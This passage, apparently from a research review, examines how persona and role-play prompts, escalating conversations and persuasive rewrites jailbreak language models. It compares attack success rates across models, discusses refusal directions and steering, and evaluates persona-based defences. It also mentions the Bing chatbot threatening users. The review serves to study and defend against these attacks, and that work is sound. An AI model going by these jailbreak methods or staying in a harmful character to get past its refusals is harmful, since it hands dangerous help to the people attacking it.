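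A sixth condition, neutral then friendly, would show how much the bad cop contributes, because it differs from the hostile-then-friendly condition only in the first message. If compliance is 50% rather than 60%, the earlier hostility added ten points, while an unchanged 60% would mean it added nothing. A seventh condition, neutral then hostile, would measure the effect of a good cop who goes first.

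The model's replies between the messages need as much care. A hostile opening might provoke a refusal, while a friendly one might get a small, harmless favour, and either reply could influence the final answer. Commitment had such a large effect in both persuasion studies that an earlier favour could easily hide the effect of tone. For the 2025 prompts that needed two turns, Meincke and colleagues generated the model's first reply once and reused it in every conversation. A good-cop bad-cop test could use the same neutral reply in all conditions to isolate the effect of tone, then repeat the experiment with the model replying freely to show what happens in a real conversation.

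With 500 conversations per condition and compliance near 50%, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about six percentage points either way. That is enough to detect the ten-point effect in the example, but only for one set of messages. Researchers would need many wordings of each tone, and should account for the number of wordings, not just the number of conversations, when estimating the uncertainty. They should also test several models, since *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that models differ in which principles of persuasion work on them.

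Some conversations could end with an ordinary exam question instead of the request. Relief temporarily impairs people's thinking, so if something similar happened in a model, the conversations that make it more compliant should also make it less accurate. If compliance rose but accuracy stayed the same, a learned social pattern would be the more likely explanation.

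## Why does the same framing work on one model and fail on another?

A persona prompt that gets past one model's refusals can fail completely on another. Possible reasons include differences in training, size, architecture and external filters, but few experiments isolate any of these factors. None of those experiments uses a good-cop bad-cop pair, so the evidence comes from single personas, escalating conversations and persuasion.

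### The same personas on seven models

In most persona experiments, the persona is all or much of the jailbreak. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, instead left an existing jailbreak unchanged and added an ordinary persona, unrelated to safety, to the system message. Each of their five personas described someone with one strong personality trait, such as openness or agreeableness. Since everything else stayed the same, any change in the attack success rate came from the persona.

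The researchers tested seven small open models from 2023 and 2024 on 50 AdvBench requests. Without a jailbreak, no model gave a harmful answer under any persona. The table gives the attack success rates for one of the three jailbreaks, which adds a string of text found by computer search to each request.

| Model | No persona | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
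| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The conscientious persona raised the rate by 56 points for Llama 2 7B, did not change it for Llama 2 13B, and lowered it by 2 to 12 points for the other five models. Its effect also depended on the jailbreak, since it barely changed Llama 2 7B's results with the other two. With a jailbreak that evolves human-written prompts by trial and error, the agreeable persona cut Llama 3.1's rate from 54% to 2% but raised Mistral's from 8% to 18%. Park and colleagues conclude that no trait is safe or unsafe in itself.

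At least one persona raised the rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of three jailbreaks and seven models. In nine of those 18, the largest rise was four percentage points or less, which is one or two requests out of 50. With five personas to choose from, one will often come out slightly above the baseline by chance, so the count of 18 makes the effect look more regular than it is.

The effects were more consistent within a single combination of model and jailbreak. For Llama 2 13B and the jailbreak in the table, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the personas and kept ten versions of each. Ranked by average rate, the five traits stayed in the same order, with openness highest and agreeableness lowest. But whether a persona raised or lowered the rate could still depend on its wording. The original agreeable persona lowered the rate to 6%, from 14% with no persona, while its paraphrases averaged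 18.4%.

Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts of the kind people share online for everyday tasks. On Llama 2 13B, the prompts changed the 14% rate by between −10 and +50 points. On Llama 2 7B, all 15 raised the rate, but they ranked differently by effect than on the 13B model.

| Role | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 14% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
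| Executive assistant | 10% | 38% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |

A philosophy tutor persona that encourages open discussion of ethics could plausibly make a model refuse less often. It is much harder to explain why a data analyst persona would do so in one model but not in a larger model from the same family.

Even the largest effect depends on the requests. On all 520 AdvBench requests, the conscientious persona again raised Llama 2 7B's jailbreak success rate, from 1.5% to 53.9%. On two other lists of harmful requests, the rate stayed at zero under every persona. Those zeros are probably real, because the researchers graded the answers by searching for refusal phrases, which usually overcounts successes. The results also depend on how much randomness there is in the model's answers. The main experiments always took the most probable next token. When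 the researchers instead sampled tokens at a standard setting, Llama 2 7B's success rate with no persona rose from 2% to 20%, and the gaps between personas narrowed.

### With and without the earlier conversation

Models also differ in how much the earlier conversation affects them. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested this with 1,500 conversations that begin with harmless questions and reach a harmful request in the fifth message. They sent each conversation in full, then sent its last message alone in a new session. The model plays no character in most of these conversations, so this tests gradual escalation rather than personas. Each cell gives the attack success rate for the last message alone, then for the full conversation.

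| Model | Illegal activities | Offensive content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% → 33.5% | 88.0% → 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% → 59.4% | 73.8% → 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% → 43.9% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% → 24.1% | 78.8% → 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% → 14.4% | 71.2% → 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% → 1.7% | 0.6% → 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

For illegal activities, the earlier messages added about 32 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

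The offensive-content requests come closer to role-play, because the last message asks for a first-person article by someone who holds an offensive view. The OpenAI models complied with these requests most of the time even without the earlier messages, and the other two almost never did, so the earlier messages can't explain the gap. The developers may have set different limits on what their models can write. If a developer allows its model to explain a repugnant view for educational purposes, the grader may count an answer as a jailbreak even though the developer would consider it acceptable.

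In two of the OpenAI models, the earlier messages made the offensive requests less successful. Kumarappan and Mujoo had noticed while designing the conversations that repeated mentions of a sensitive topic led to more refusals. A long build-up can therefore increase refusals as well as reduce them, and the same may be true of several messages of bad-cop threats.

### Prompts chosen because they worked

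Some differences between models come from how researchers choose their prompts. Suppose someone writes 50 jailbreaks, each with a true success rate of 10% on each of two models. They try every jailbreak on 20 requests with the first model and keep the one that succeeds most often. By luck alone, that jailbreak will usually have succeeded five or six times, an apparent rate of 25% to 30%. On the second model, it will succeed about 10% of the time, so the first model will look much weaker even though the two are equally vulnerable.

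Testing the winning prompt on new requests would show whether it had won by luck, because a lucky prompt's rate would fall to about 10% on the first model too. If the rate stayed high on the first model and fell only on the second, the prompt would be a better fit for the first.

The same bias can make a new model look more robust than it is. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreaks against its earlier models, then tested both those models and Astra on a fixed set of these prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models were bound to do worse on prompts designed to beat them. Half the prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training. These are a fair test of whether that training generalised, but Astra still had an advantage because they were written against other models.

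A prompt doesn't always work best on the model that produced it. The personas that GPT-4 wrote for Shah and colleagues succeeded more often on Claude 2 than on GPT-4. Park and colleagues tuned their jailbreaks without a persona, which should make models look most vulnerable in that condition. In the first table, all five personas did lower the jailbreak success rate for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, perhaps only because the tuned text no longer fitted the prompt as well. But all five raised it for Llama 2 7B, which the tuning can't explain.

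The researchers also retuned the jailbreak with each persona already in the system message. This gave no consistent improvement, and about 80% of the resulting strings were identical to the originals. The personas in this experiment apparently affected how the model responded to the jailbreak.

### Filters outside the model

A user who gets no harmful answer often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes the model's trained refusals and the classifiers around the model as separate layers. The jailbreak tests in the Astra system card leave out the production safeguards, so they measure the model alone. A test of the finished product measures both layers together, so a persona that fails there may still have worked on the model.

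Missing replies can change a comparison considerably, as Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found with three recent Anthropic models. Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models called the answer harmful. Three of the attacks bear on persona prompts:

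- Fixed templates apply a standard disguise to the request, such as a cipher or a DAN-style role.
- Persuasion has another model rewrite the request once, using tactics that include appeals to authority and role-play.
- Tree search has another model try many rewrites and build on the most promising ones.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
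| Persuasion, all prompts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, prompts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Tree search, all requests | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, prompts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Tree search succeeded on a much smaller share of all requests to Fable 5 than to Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that got a reply, the two were almost equally vulnerable. Franco could see only the returned text, so it's unclear whether the model or something around it withheld the missing replies. The differences under persuasion remain when only prompts that got a reply are counted, so they are better evidence that the models differ.

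### What training can explain

Developers know the famous role-play prompts and can train their models to refuse them. Franco's results fit this explanation. Persuasive rewrites succeeded about 18 times as often as fixed templates on Opus 4.8 and about 10 times as often on Fable 5, although neither method reacts to the model's replies. Each persuasive rewrite has new wording, while a DAN prompt has been public for years.

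The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because some of the templates are ciphers and encodings, which can fail for other reasons. The reported rate also combines the role-play template with five others. But only 80 attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8, so even if all of them used role-play, it would have worked on about 1% of the requests.

Shen and colleagues' reworded prompts showed that protection is brittle when a model learns to refuse familiar wording. OpenAI included prompts from the unfamiliar attacker in its test to check for this weakness, and it reports that Astra had high refusal rates across the evaluations.

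Training on long conversations could explain some of the differences that Kumarappan and Mujoo found. GPT-4o mini refused nearly all the requests about illegal activities when they arrived alone, but complied with a third of them when they came at the end of a conversation, so its refusals didn't reliably carry over to longer contexts. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been better trained for long conversations. It may also have had a stricter policy or an effective filter. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that the safety system check the last message both by itself and in context. That should help most with a model like GPT-4o mini, which usually refused the last message when it stood alone.

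Some models may also resist better because their assistant persona is firmer, but the *Assistant Axis* experiments covered too few models to show whether this holds in general. The everyday role prompts also fit this explanation poorly. The data analyst prompt raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 2% to 74%, and if an analyst is as close to the assistant in that model as in Gemma and Qwen, the prompt did so without taking the model far from its usual character.

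Park and colleagues found a direction in Llama 2 13B's activations that tracks the results more closely. Measured just before the answer begins, it separates jailbreaks that succeed from those that fail. Personas that moved the model further along this direction had higher attack success rates, with a correlation of 0.94, or 0.61 for the 15 everyday roles. The researchers didn't steer the model along the direction, so they can't say that it causes the difference. Their results do suggest that a persona with no apparent connection to safety can still shift the activations that predict refusal.

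### System messages, reasoning and size

A model that reliably prioritizes the system message over the user's messages should resist a user who tries to replace its rules with a persona. OpenAI reports that Astra passed 99.99% of its tests in which users tried to override higher-priority instructions. This protection applies only when the two messages conflict, and a user's persona prompt doesn't conflict with a system message that doesn't mention harmful requests or role-play. When the persona is itself in the system message, as in Park and colleagues' experiment, giving that message more priority could make the model stay in character more consistently. Nobody seems to have tested how changing only the training that teaches this priority affects persona prompts.

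The effect of reasoning before answering is similarly hard to isolate. OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow safety rules and resist attempts to get around them. But its newer models also have newer safety training, so reasoning alone may not explain their better results. Chowdhury and colleagues' test of Qwen3 14B is a cleaner comparison, and there reasoning made little difference. However, that is one fairly small model, and training a model to reason about its safety rules might work better.

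Larger models aren't consistently harder or easier to jailbreak. With the full conversation about illegal activities, the largest GPT-5 model complied 43.9% of the time, GPT-5 mini 24.1% and GPT-5 nano 14.4%. But for offensive content, GPT-5 nano complied more often than GPT-5 mini, and GPT-4o mini complied more often than GPT-4o. A larger model might follow an escalating conversation better, or write a more detailed answer that a grader is more likely to count as harmful. Developers may also train the sizes differently, so even a comparison within one family doesn't isolate the effect of size.

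### Does architecture matter?

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, which use attention to look back at earlier tokens directly. State-space and recurrent models instead carry forward a running summary and update it with each token. A role-play prompt might affect these designs differently, because a transformer can look back at the persona text as it answers, while the other models rely on their summary of it.

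Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared the designs. For each model, they took the direction that a role-play wrapper adds to a harmful request, p, and the refusal direction, r, and measured how closely the two line up:

similarity = (p · r) / (length of p × length of r)

A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The researchers measured some models at the output of a single layer and others in the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured the two transformers both ways.

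| Model | Architecture | Single layer's output | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | State-space | −0.30 | Not compared |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | State-space | −0.30 | Not compared |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | −0.49 | Not compared |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | +0.08 | +0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | Transformer | −0.11 | +0.74 |

In the running total, the transformers' persona and refusal directions point much the same way. In the other models, which were measured at a different place, the two directions mostly oppose each other. In the output of a single layer, the similarity between the transformers' two directions is close to zero. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the split between the transformers and the other models depends as much on where the directions are measured as on the architecture.

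It also poorly predicts which models comply. A strong persona jailbreak succeeded 97% of the time on Mistral and 1% of the time on Llama 3.1, although both are transformers and both showed the positive alignment. A wrapper that pushes the activations towards refusal should presumably make both models refuse more. On Falcon-Mamba, the state-space model, the jailbreak succeeded 98% of the time. The researchers attribute Llama's resistance to heavier safety training.

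Other results suggest that refusal works in a broadly similar way across architectures. Bosco and Srinivasan found a rotation that maps Llama's activations onto Falcon-Mamba's and used it to transfer Llama's refusal direction. Removing that direction from Falcon-Mamba raised its rate of harmful answers from 10.5% to 44.0%, while removing a random direction transferred in a similar way left the rate at 9.0%. They could detect harmful requests almost perfectly from the activations of a state-space model designed for writing code, but strengthening the refusal direction never produced coherent refusals, because the model had received little safety training and had little refusal behaviour to strengthen.

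The same experiments suggest why good refusal training might not be enough against personas. In Falcon-Mamba, strengthening refusal cut the success rate of a jailbreak that dictates the start of the answer from 98.0% to 5.0%, but a persona jailbreak fell only from 81.5% to 30.0%. Many of the remaining answers opened with a disclaimer, then returned to the character and complied. On Mistral, strengthening refusal raised the persona jailbreak's success rate from 63.5% to 78.0%. When the researchers also suppressed the persona direction in Falcon-Mamba, the persona jailbreak's success rate there fell to 17.5%, but this didn't carry over to the recurrent model or to a hybrid of the two designs. A model may therefore need to resist the character as well as the request, and how to achieve that seems to vary by model.

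### Where the 2026 models stand

Developers report progress against jailbreaks in general but publish little about personas. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built those tests from prompts that had jailbroken earlier models, as it did for the system card, the gap overstates the improvement.

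The system card also tests Astra against attackers who change their approach from one message to the next. The model passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them:

chance of passing = (1 − chance that one attempt succeeds)ⁿ

This formula assumes that the n attempts are independent. If so, a model that withstands 99% of single attempts would withstand 100 in a row only 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those used in its training. OpenAI breaks down the results for fixed jailbreaks by subject, such as biology and violence, and the results for conversations by number of attempts, but neither breakdown includes a separate rate for role-play.

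Anthropic's summaries have the same limitation for this purpose. They group results by area of risk and length of conversation, so a model could have improved against role-play and worsened against another tactic without either change showing in the summaries. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 in its tests of harmful requests, with a high rate of harmless replies to single messages. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performed comparably to Sonnet 4.6, and says it updated its tests of longer conversations to keep up with new adversarial behaviour.

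Franco's tests address the question more directly because they separate fixed templates from persuasion, though the persuasion includes more than role-play. They also show that a newer model isn't always more resistant. A single persuasive rewrite succeeded on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63% of requests to its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may have written more persuasive prompts. Tree search used the same newer attacker against Fable 5.1, but its success rate among prompts that got a reply rose only from 9.7% to 12.1%. So the newer attacker may not explain the whole increase, unless better writing matters much more when there is only one try.

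The models' weak points differed as well. Opus 4.8 was more likely than the Fable models to help with ransomware and other technical attacks, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation. Persuasion worked on Fable 5.1 for 45.6% of the requests about psychological manipulation, about six times its average across all requests.

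## What does a role-played answer show about the model?

When a good character refuses and a bad one complies, the same model has written both answers. The prompt asked for both, so the bad character's answer is not necessarily the honest one. The studies in this section cover single personas, assigned roles and jailbreaks in general, but none of them uses a good-cop bad-cop pair.

### Four conclusions from one answer

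Suppose the model, playing the brutal critic, writes that nothing happens between chapters six and nineteen of the novel. An evaluator might draw any of four conclusions about the model, and each needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence for the novel |
|---|---|
| The model can write such text | One brutal review |
| The model has the knowledge | Reviews that find known faults in some books and don't invent them in others |
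| The model would act this way when a user asks | The share of ordinary requests for bluntness that get a blunt review |
| The model tends to act this way unprompted | Harsh reviews when users only ask what it thinks |

When a model plays a brutal critic, a single review shows less about its knowledge of the book than it seems to, because such a critic will call part of any book dull. A model that had seen only the first chapter could have written the same criticism. Similarly, a model answering a dangerous request in a persona can confidently give a recipe that doesn't work.

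How the evaluator got the answer also matters. Someone who keeps adjusting the prompt until the critic writes a savage review learns that the model can produce one, but not how often an ordinary user would get one. The example's only evidence of how the model behaves when it isn't asked to play a role is its gushing first reply, which suggests a tendency to flatter.

A developer worried about misuse mainly needs to know whether the model has dangerous knowledge and gives it to people who ask. Someone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised needs to know what it does unprompted, and the answer it gives while playing a bad character is the weakest evidence of that.

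### Role-play all the way down

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that everything a chatbot writes is role-play, including its ordinary answers. The chatbot starts out playing the helpful character its prompt describes, but the conversation can overwrite that description. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and professed love for one. On this account, the conversations had led it to play characters that are common in fiction, such as the rejected lover.

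"Role play with large language models" compares the model to a player in a game of 20 questions who never chooses an object. When a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, it answers each question in a way that fits its earlier answers. If the user asks it to reveal the object, then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, the model hasn't settled on one character from the range that fits the conversation so far.

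Regenerating the review is also a rough test of the brutal critic. If chapters six to nineteen keep coming up, something in the book is probably responsible. The complaints are made up if they are about a different part of the book each time.

Shanahan and colleagues accept that a jailbreak shows the model can produce disagreeable characters. In their view, it doesn't reveal an entity with its own agenda, because a base model has no authentic voice and it is "role-play all the way down". This should not be very reassuring, since it also means the polite assistant isn't the model's true voice.

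Their argument is about base models, which have not been trained on human feedback. That training gives an instruct model a much stronger default character. In the coin-flip test described earlier, the assistant's preferences influenced what Claude wrote even when it was writing the user's words. An instruct model may therefore have something closer to its own voice than their account allows, but that voice would be the assistant's rather than the villain's.

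A harmful act is still harmful when a character performs it, as Shanahan and colleagues point out. They think that once a chatbot can affect the world, for example by sending email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look "a little moot". If the chatbot emails the brutal review to the friend who wrote the novel, the friend will be just as upset whether or not the critic was a role. The role-play account is about what the model is like and gives no reason to treat the output as safe.

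*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats a chatbot's professed desire to survive as mere role-play, because such a system has no self worth preserving. But it suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing a part and meaning it.

### Does a bad character have different preferences?

If a persona changed only the model's style, an evil persona should have the same preferences as the default assistant. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues tested this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), using two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B.

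They collected 6,000 tasks, including real chat requests, maths problems and harmful requests. The model saw two tasks at a time and chose one to complete. From many such choices, the researchers calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more reliably the model picks it. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the model's activations:

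predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at the end of the user's message, b is a constant, and w is a direction called the preference vector. On held-out tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

The researchers trained the probe without a persona, then applied it to Gemma playing six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist they call "evil". The evil character's preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15). Yet the probe's predictions from the evil character's activations correlated positively with that character's preferences (+0.24). A probe that detected only the assistant's preferences should have produced a negative correlation here too. So the two characters seem to share part of the machinery for rating tasks, even though they rate them differently.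 The shared part is modest in this case, because a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

A more direct test paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless one on the same topic and gave the model finished answers to both. On average, the probe scored the harmful task 4.52 points lower than the harmless one under the assistant persona, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. This reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. In Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

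Gilg and colleagues controlled the model's choices by adding the vector to the text of one task and subtracting it from the text of the other. As they moved the steering strength from one extreme to the other, the share of choices going to the first task rose from about 5% to 95%, averaged over the six characters. They could even make the evil character pick the harmless task, which is evidence that the vector does more than increase obedience to the persona prompt.

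On open-ended questions, the same steering raised the evil character's rating for evil from 3.14 to 4.9 but left the assistant's at the bottom of the scale. Without steering, Gemma complied with no harmful requests when given the evil persona, so a character with changed preferences still refused. Steering raised compliance to 95% for the evil character and to 45% for the assistant at the same strength. The evil persona can't fully explain the 95%, because steering produced 45% compliance without it.

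These results don't support the idea that one hidden agent plays every character. When a probe trained on one character misjudged another, its errors leaned towards the character it was trained on, with no extra lean towards the assistant. But the vector isn't the only thing that determines choices. Removing it left 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, and steering hardly worked in Qwen. When Qwen was trained to be a sadist instead of prompted, the probe barely transferred. A character that a user requests for one conversation may therefore be poor evidence about a character instilled by training.

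### A jailbroken answer can be a worse answer

Even a full answer from a bad character can misrepresent what the model knows. Checking this on dangerous questions is hard, since few graders can tell a good bomb design from a bad one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse questions that are easy to mark. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or maths, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and measured how much accuracy the jailbreak cost:

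jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of school maths problems right. Under one jailbreak, PAIR, the tax (the relative drop in accuracy) reached 91%, leaving accuracy at about 8%. PAIR has another model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, using role play, fictional scenarios and emotional manipulation, so the result is relevant to personas but doesn't isolate their effect.

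Telling the model to ignore the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, and filling the context with examples of compliance reduced it only slightly. The losses therefore came from particular jailbreaks, not from the refusal training. A jailbreak's success rate also did not predict how much it reduced accuracy.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested a model's existing safety training by rewording maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse 92.8% of them. For comparison, they made equally odd but harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions. The PAIR jailbreak got answers to more than 99% of the bomb and drug versions, but jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 26% relative to the unicorn versions. In one published example, a model correctly calculated that two workers' earnings in cargo differed by 20 kilograms, but it answered 7 when the cargo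 was changed to contraband and a jailbreak was used to get past the refusal.

These models date from 2024, and larger Llama models lost no less performance than smaller ones. By contrast, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that more capable models lost less. It tested five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, with 28 jailbreaks on five biology benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 lost very little at its highest thinking effort. Losses tended to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, and they were also substantial in preliminary tests of longer, multi-step work.

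A wrong answer from a model playing a villain is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, especially if the model is an older one. A jailbroken answer from a recent model may be good enough to be dangerous.

### Criminal roles and criminal dispositions

In *PRISON*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the "criminal potential" of eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They took 60 scenes from ten crime films and had GPT-4o change the names and settings. Each model played a criminal for five turns, writing a private thought and then a response in each turn. GPT-4o then checked every sentence of the responses for five traits: false statements, framing someone, psychological manipulation, faked emotion and excuses for wrongdoing.

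In every model, more than half of the sentences had at least one criminal trait. Explicitly instructing the model to commit a further crime raised that share by only about five percentage points in most models. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that criminal traits emerge without being requested.

That is hard to accept because, even without the explicit instruction to kill, the prompts included instructions to forget being an AI and fully embody the character, and the background story supplied the crime. In one scene, the character has hit another car, hidden the driver's body in its trunk and driven to a lake to sink it. The driver then turns out to be alive. Without an instruction to kill him, the model must still either act like this man or play the role badly.

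The evidence of intent has the same weakness. For every trait, the judge had to find the intention stated in the private thought. But the prompt required that thought to stay in character too, so a thought about deceiving the police is part of the role-play and not independent evidence of the model's aims.

The researchers also tested harmless everyday topics, such as diet and music, and found traits in under 0.5% of sentences. This shows that the judge doesn't flag criminal traits indiscriminately. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the role from that of the situation, because both changed at once. Testing an honest character in the same car crash would have been more informative.

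The scores are still of some use for comparing how readily models write manipulation and lies for a criminal character. GPT-4o's share was about 15% lower than GPT-3.5's, and with the explicit instruction it fell from 60% to 36% over the five turns. Such differences in behaviour under the same kind of assignment could matter to a company whose users write role-play. Wu and colleagues recommend treating criminal potential as a "context-conditioned risk indicator". That is much safer than reading it as a criminal disposition, especially as they also cast the same models as detectives.

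### Imitating the loss of a persona

Some prompts are meant to remove the assistant persona so that a chatbot writes like a base model. But the result may still be the assistant imitating a base model, writing in a different style while keeping its usual habits.

One way to check whether an instruct model is only imitating a base model is to look for habits that a change of style wouldn't hide. Instruct models tend to give a narrow range of answers when asked for something arbitrary, such as a surname or a random number, while a base model's answers vary more. If the supposedly unmasked model keeps choosing the same few surnames, it is probably imitating. Researchers with access to next-token probabilities can compare them directly with those of a real base model on the same text.

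The brutal critic may be an imitation in this sense. A chatbot asked to be brutal might write a tidy list of faults followed by some encouragement, and a reader could mistake this for the model's unfiltered opinion because it is ruder than the first review. This objection undermines the inference that an answer shows what the model is really like once the persona has gone. The answer can still be just as harmful, since a model imitating a villain can supply a working recipe.

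### Controls that separate the readings

An evaluator can separate many of these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. For the novel, the evaluator would use a named critic with no particular temper, ask the ordinary assistant the same question without role-play, and give every reviewer a second version of the book with a lively middle. The invented percentages below give the share of reviews that call chapters six to nineteen dull.

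| Reviewer | Original novel | Version with a lively middle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 20% | 5% |
| Named critic, no temper | 30% | 10% |
| Brutal critic | 85% | 80% |

The brutal critic condemns the chapters most often, but it condemns lively chapters almost as often as dull ones, so we learn little about the book from its verdict. The even-tempered critic complains much less, but its complaints depend far more on what the chapters contain.

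The neutral persona is necessary because any character may change the result. In the experiment with villains' names, even ordinary names weakened Gemini's refusals. In Gilg and colleagues' study, telling Gemma that it was a helpful assistant barely changed its preferences, which had a 0.975 correlation with its preferences without a prompt. A harmless but elaborate character, an AI that believes it has an inner life, narrowed the preference gap between harmful and harmless tasks without reversing it. Without that comparison, the evil persona's entire effect would seem to come from its being evil.

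For a dangerous request, a harmless question of the same form with a known answer, like the unicorn problems, serves the same purpose as the lively version. If the model playing the villain gets that question wrong too, the role or the rest of the prompt has probably made it less accurate, and its mistakes on the dangerous question are weak evidence of what it knows.

Asking the same question without role-play shows what the ordinary assistant does on request. To learn what it does unprompted, the evaluator must also leave the harmful option out of the question. For the scene by the lake, the evaluator could describe the crash as a user, ask what to do next, and count how often the assistant suggests anything other than calling an ambulance.

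## Can a persona also make a model safer?

If playing a villain can weaken a model's refusals, playing a trustworthy character might strengthen them. A developer can describe such a character in the prompt, hold the model's activations near the assistant persona, or train a second character to review what the model has written. A developer can also use a separate classifier, which involves no character, to check the conversation for dangerous content. Researchers have tested these defences against single personas, other jailbreaks and concealed misbehaviour, but apparently not against a good-cop bad-cop pair.

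### A trustworthy character in the prompt

Collu and colleagues, who used villains' biographies to get dangerous answers, also tried using personas to prevent them. In the 2024 version of their study, they told the model to act as a virtuous character who never gives dangerous instructions, even in a hypothetical or fictional setting. In a variant, several characters worked together to restrain the reply. They started with 160 jailbreaks, found which ones worked on each undefended model, and retried those with the good characters in place.

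| Model | Jailbreaks that worked undefended | Blocked by one good character | Blocked by several |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 114 | 91% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89 | 28% | 37% |

The defence worked well on GPT-3.5-turbo and poorly on Gemini, and both models are now several generations old. The Gemini figures may also overstate its effect. The test kept only jailbreaks that had already succeeded, and some of those would probably have failed on a second try without any defence. If a quarter of them would have failed anyway, that would account for most of the 28% on Gemini, but the defence would still have blocked most of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5-turbo.

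This defence needs only a short piece of text, so it adds almost no computation. However, the defended models usually refused any role-play that involved an unethical character, so a novelist might not be able to use them to write a villain's dialogue. In one example, ChatGPT also refused to explain how to make a fire until the user specified a campfire. Collu and colleagues didn't measure how often the defended models refused harmless requests. They also found that a model sometimes stopped playing its good character when the description came in the first message rather than in ChatGPT's custom instructions.

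### Does a good character define its opposite?

Overall, the defence made jailbreaks less successful on both models. According to the Waluigi argument, describing a virtuous character can make its opposite easier to evoke. If this were the main effect of a good persona, the defence should have made jailbreaks more successful.

The Gemini results contain a little evidence for the objection. Of the 71 jailbreaks that failed on the undefended model, three did better against the version with several good characters. But 33 jailbreaks that had worked stopped working, and the three reversals could easily be random variation between answers. Running the undefended model twice would have shown how many results change by chance.

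In an earlier version of the study, the defended ChatGPT sometimes responded to a fictional jailbreak by joining in the story and having the hero persuade the villain to reform, instead of refusing. These are individual replies rather than a measured rate, but they show that putting a good character beside a bad one doesn't always help the bad one.

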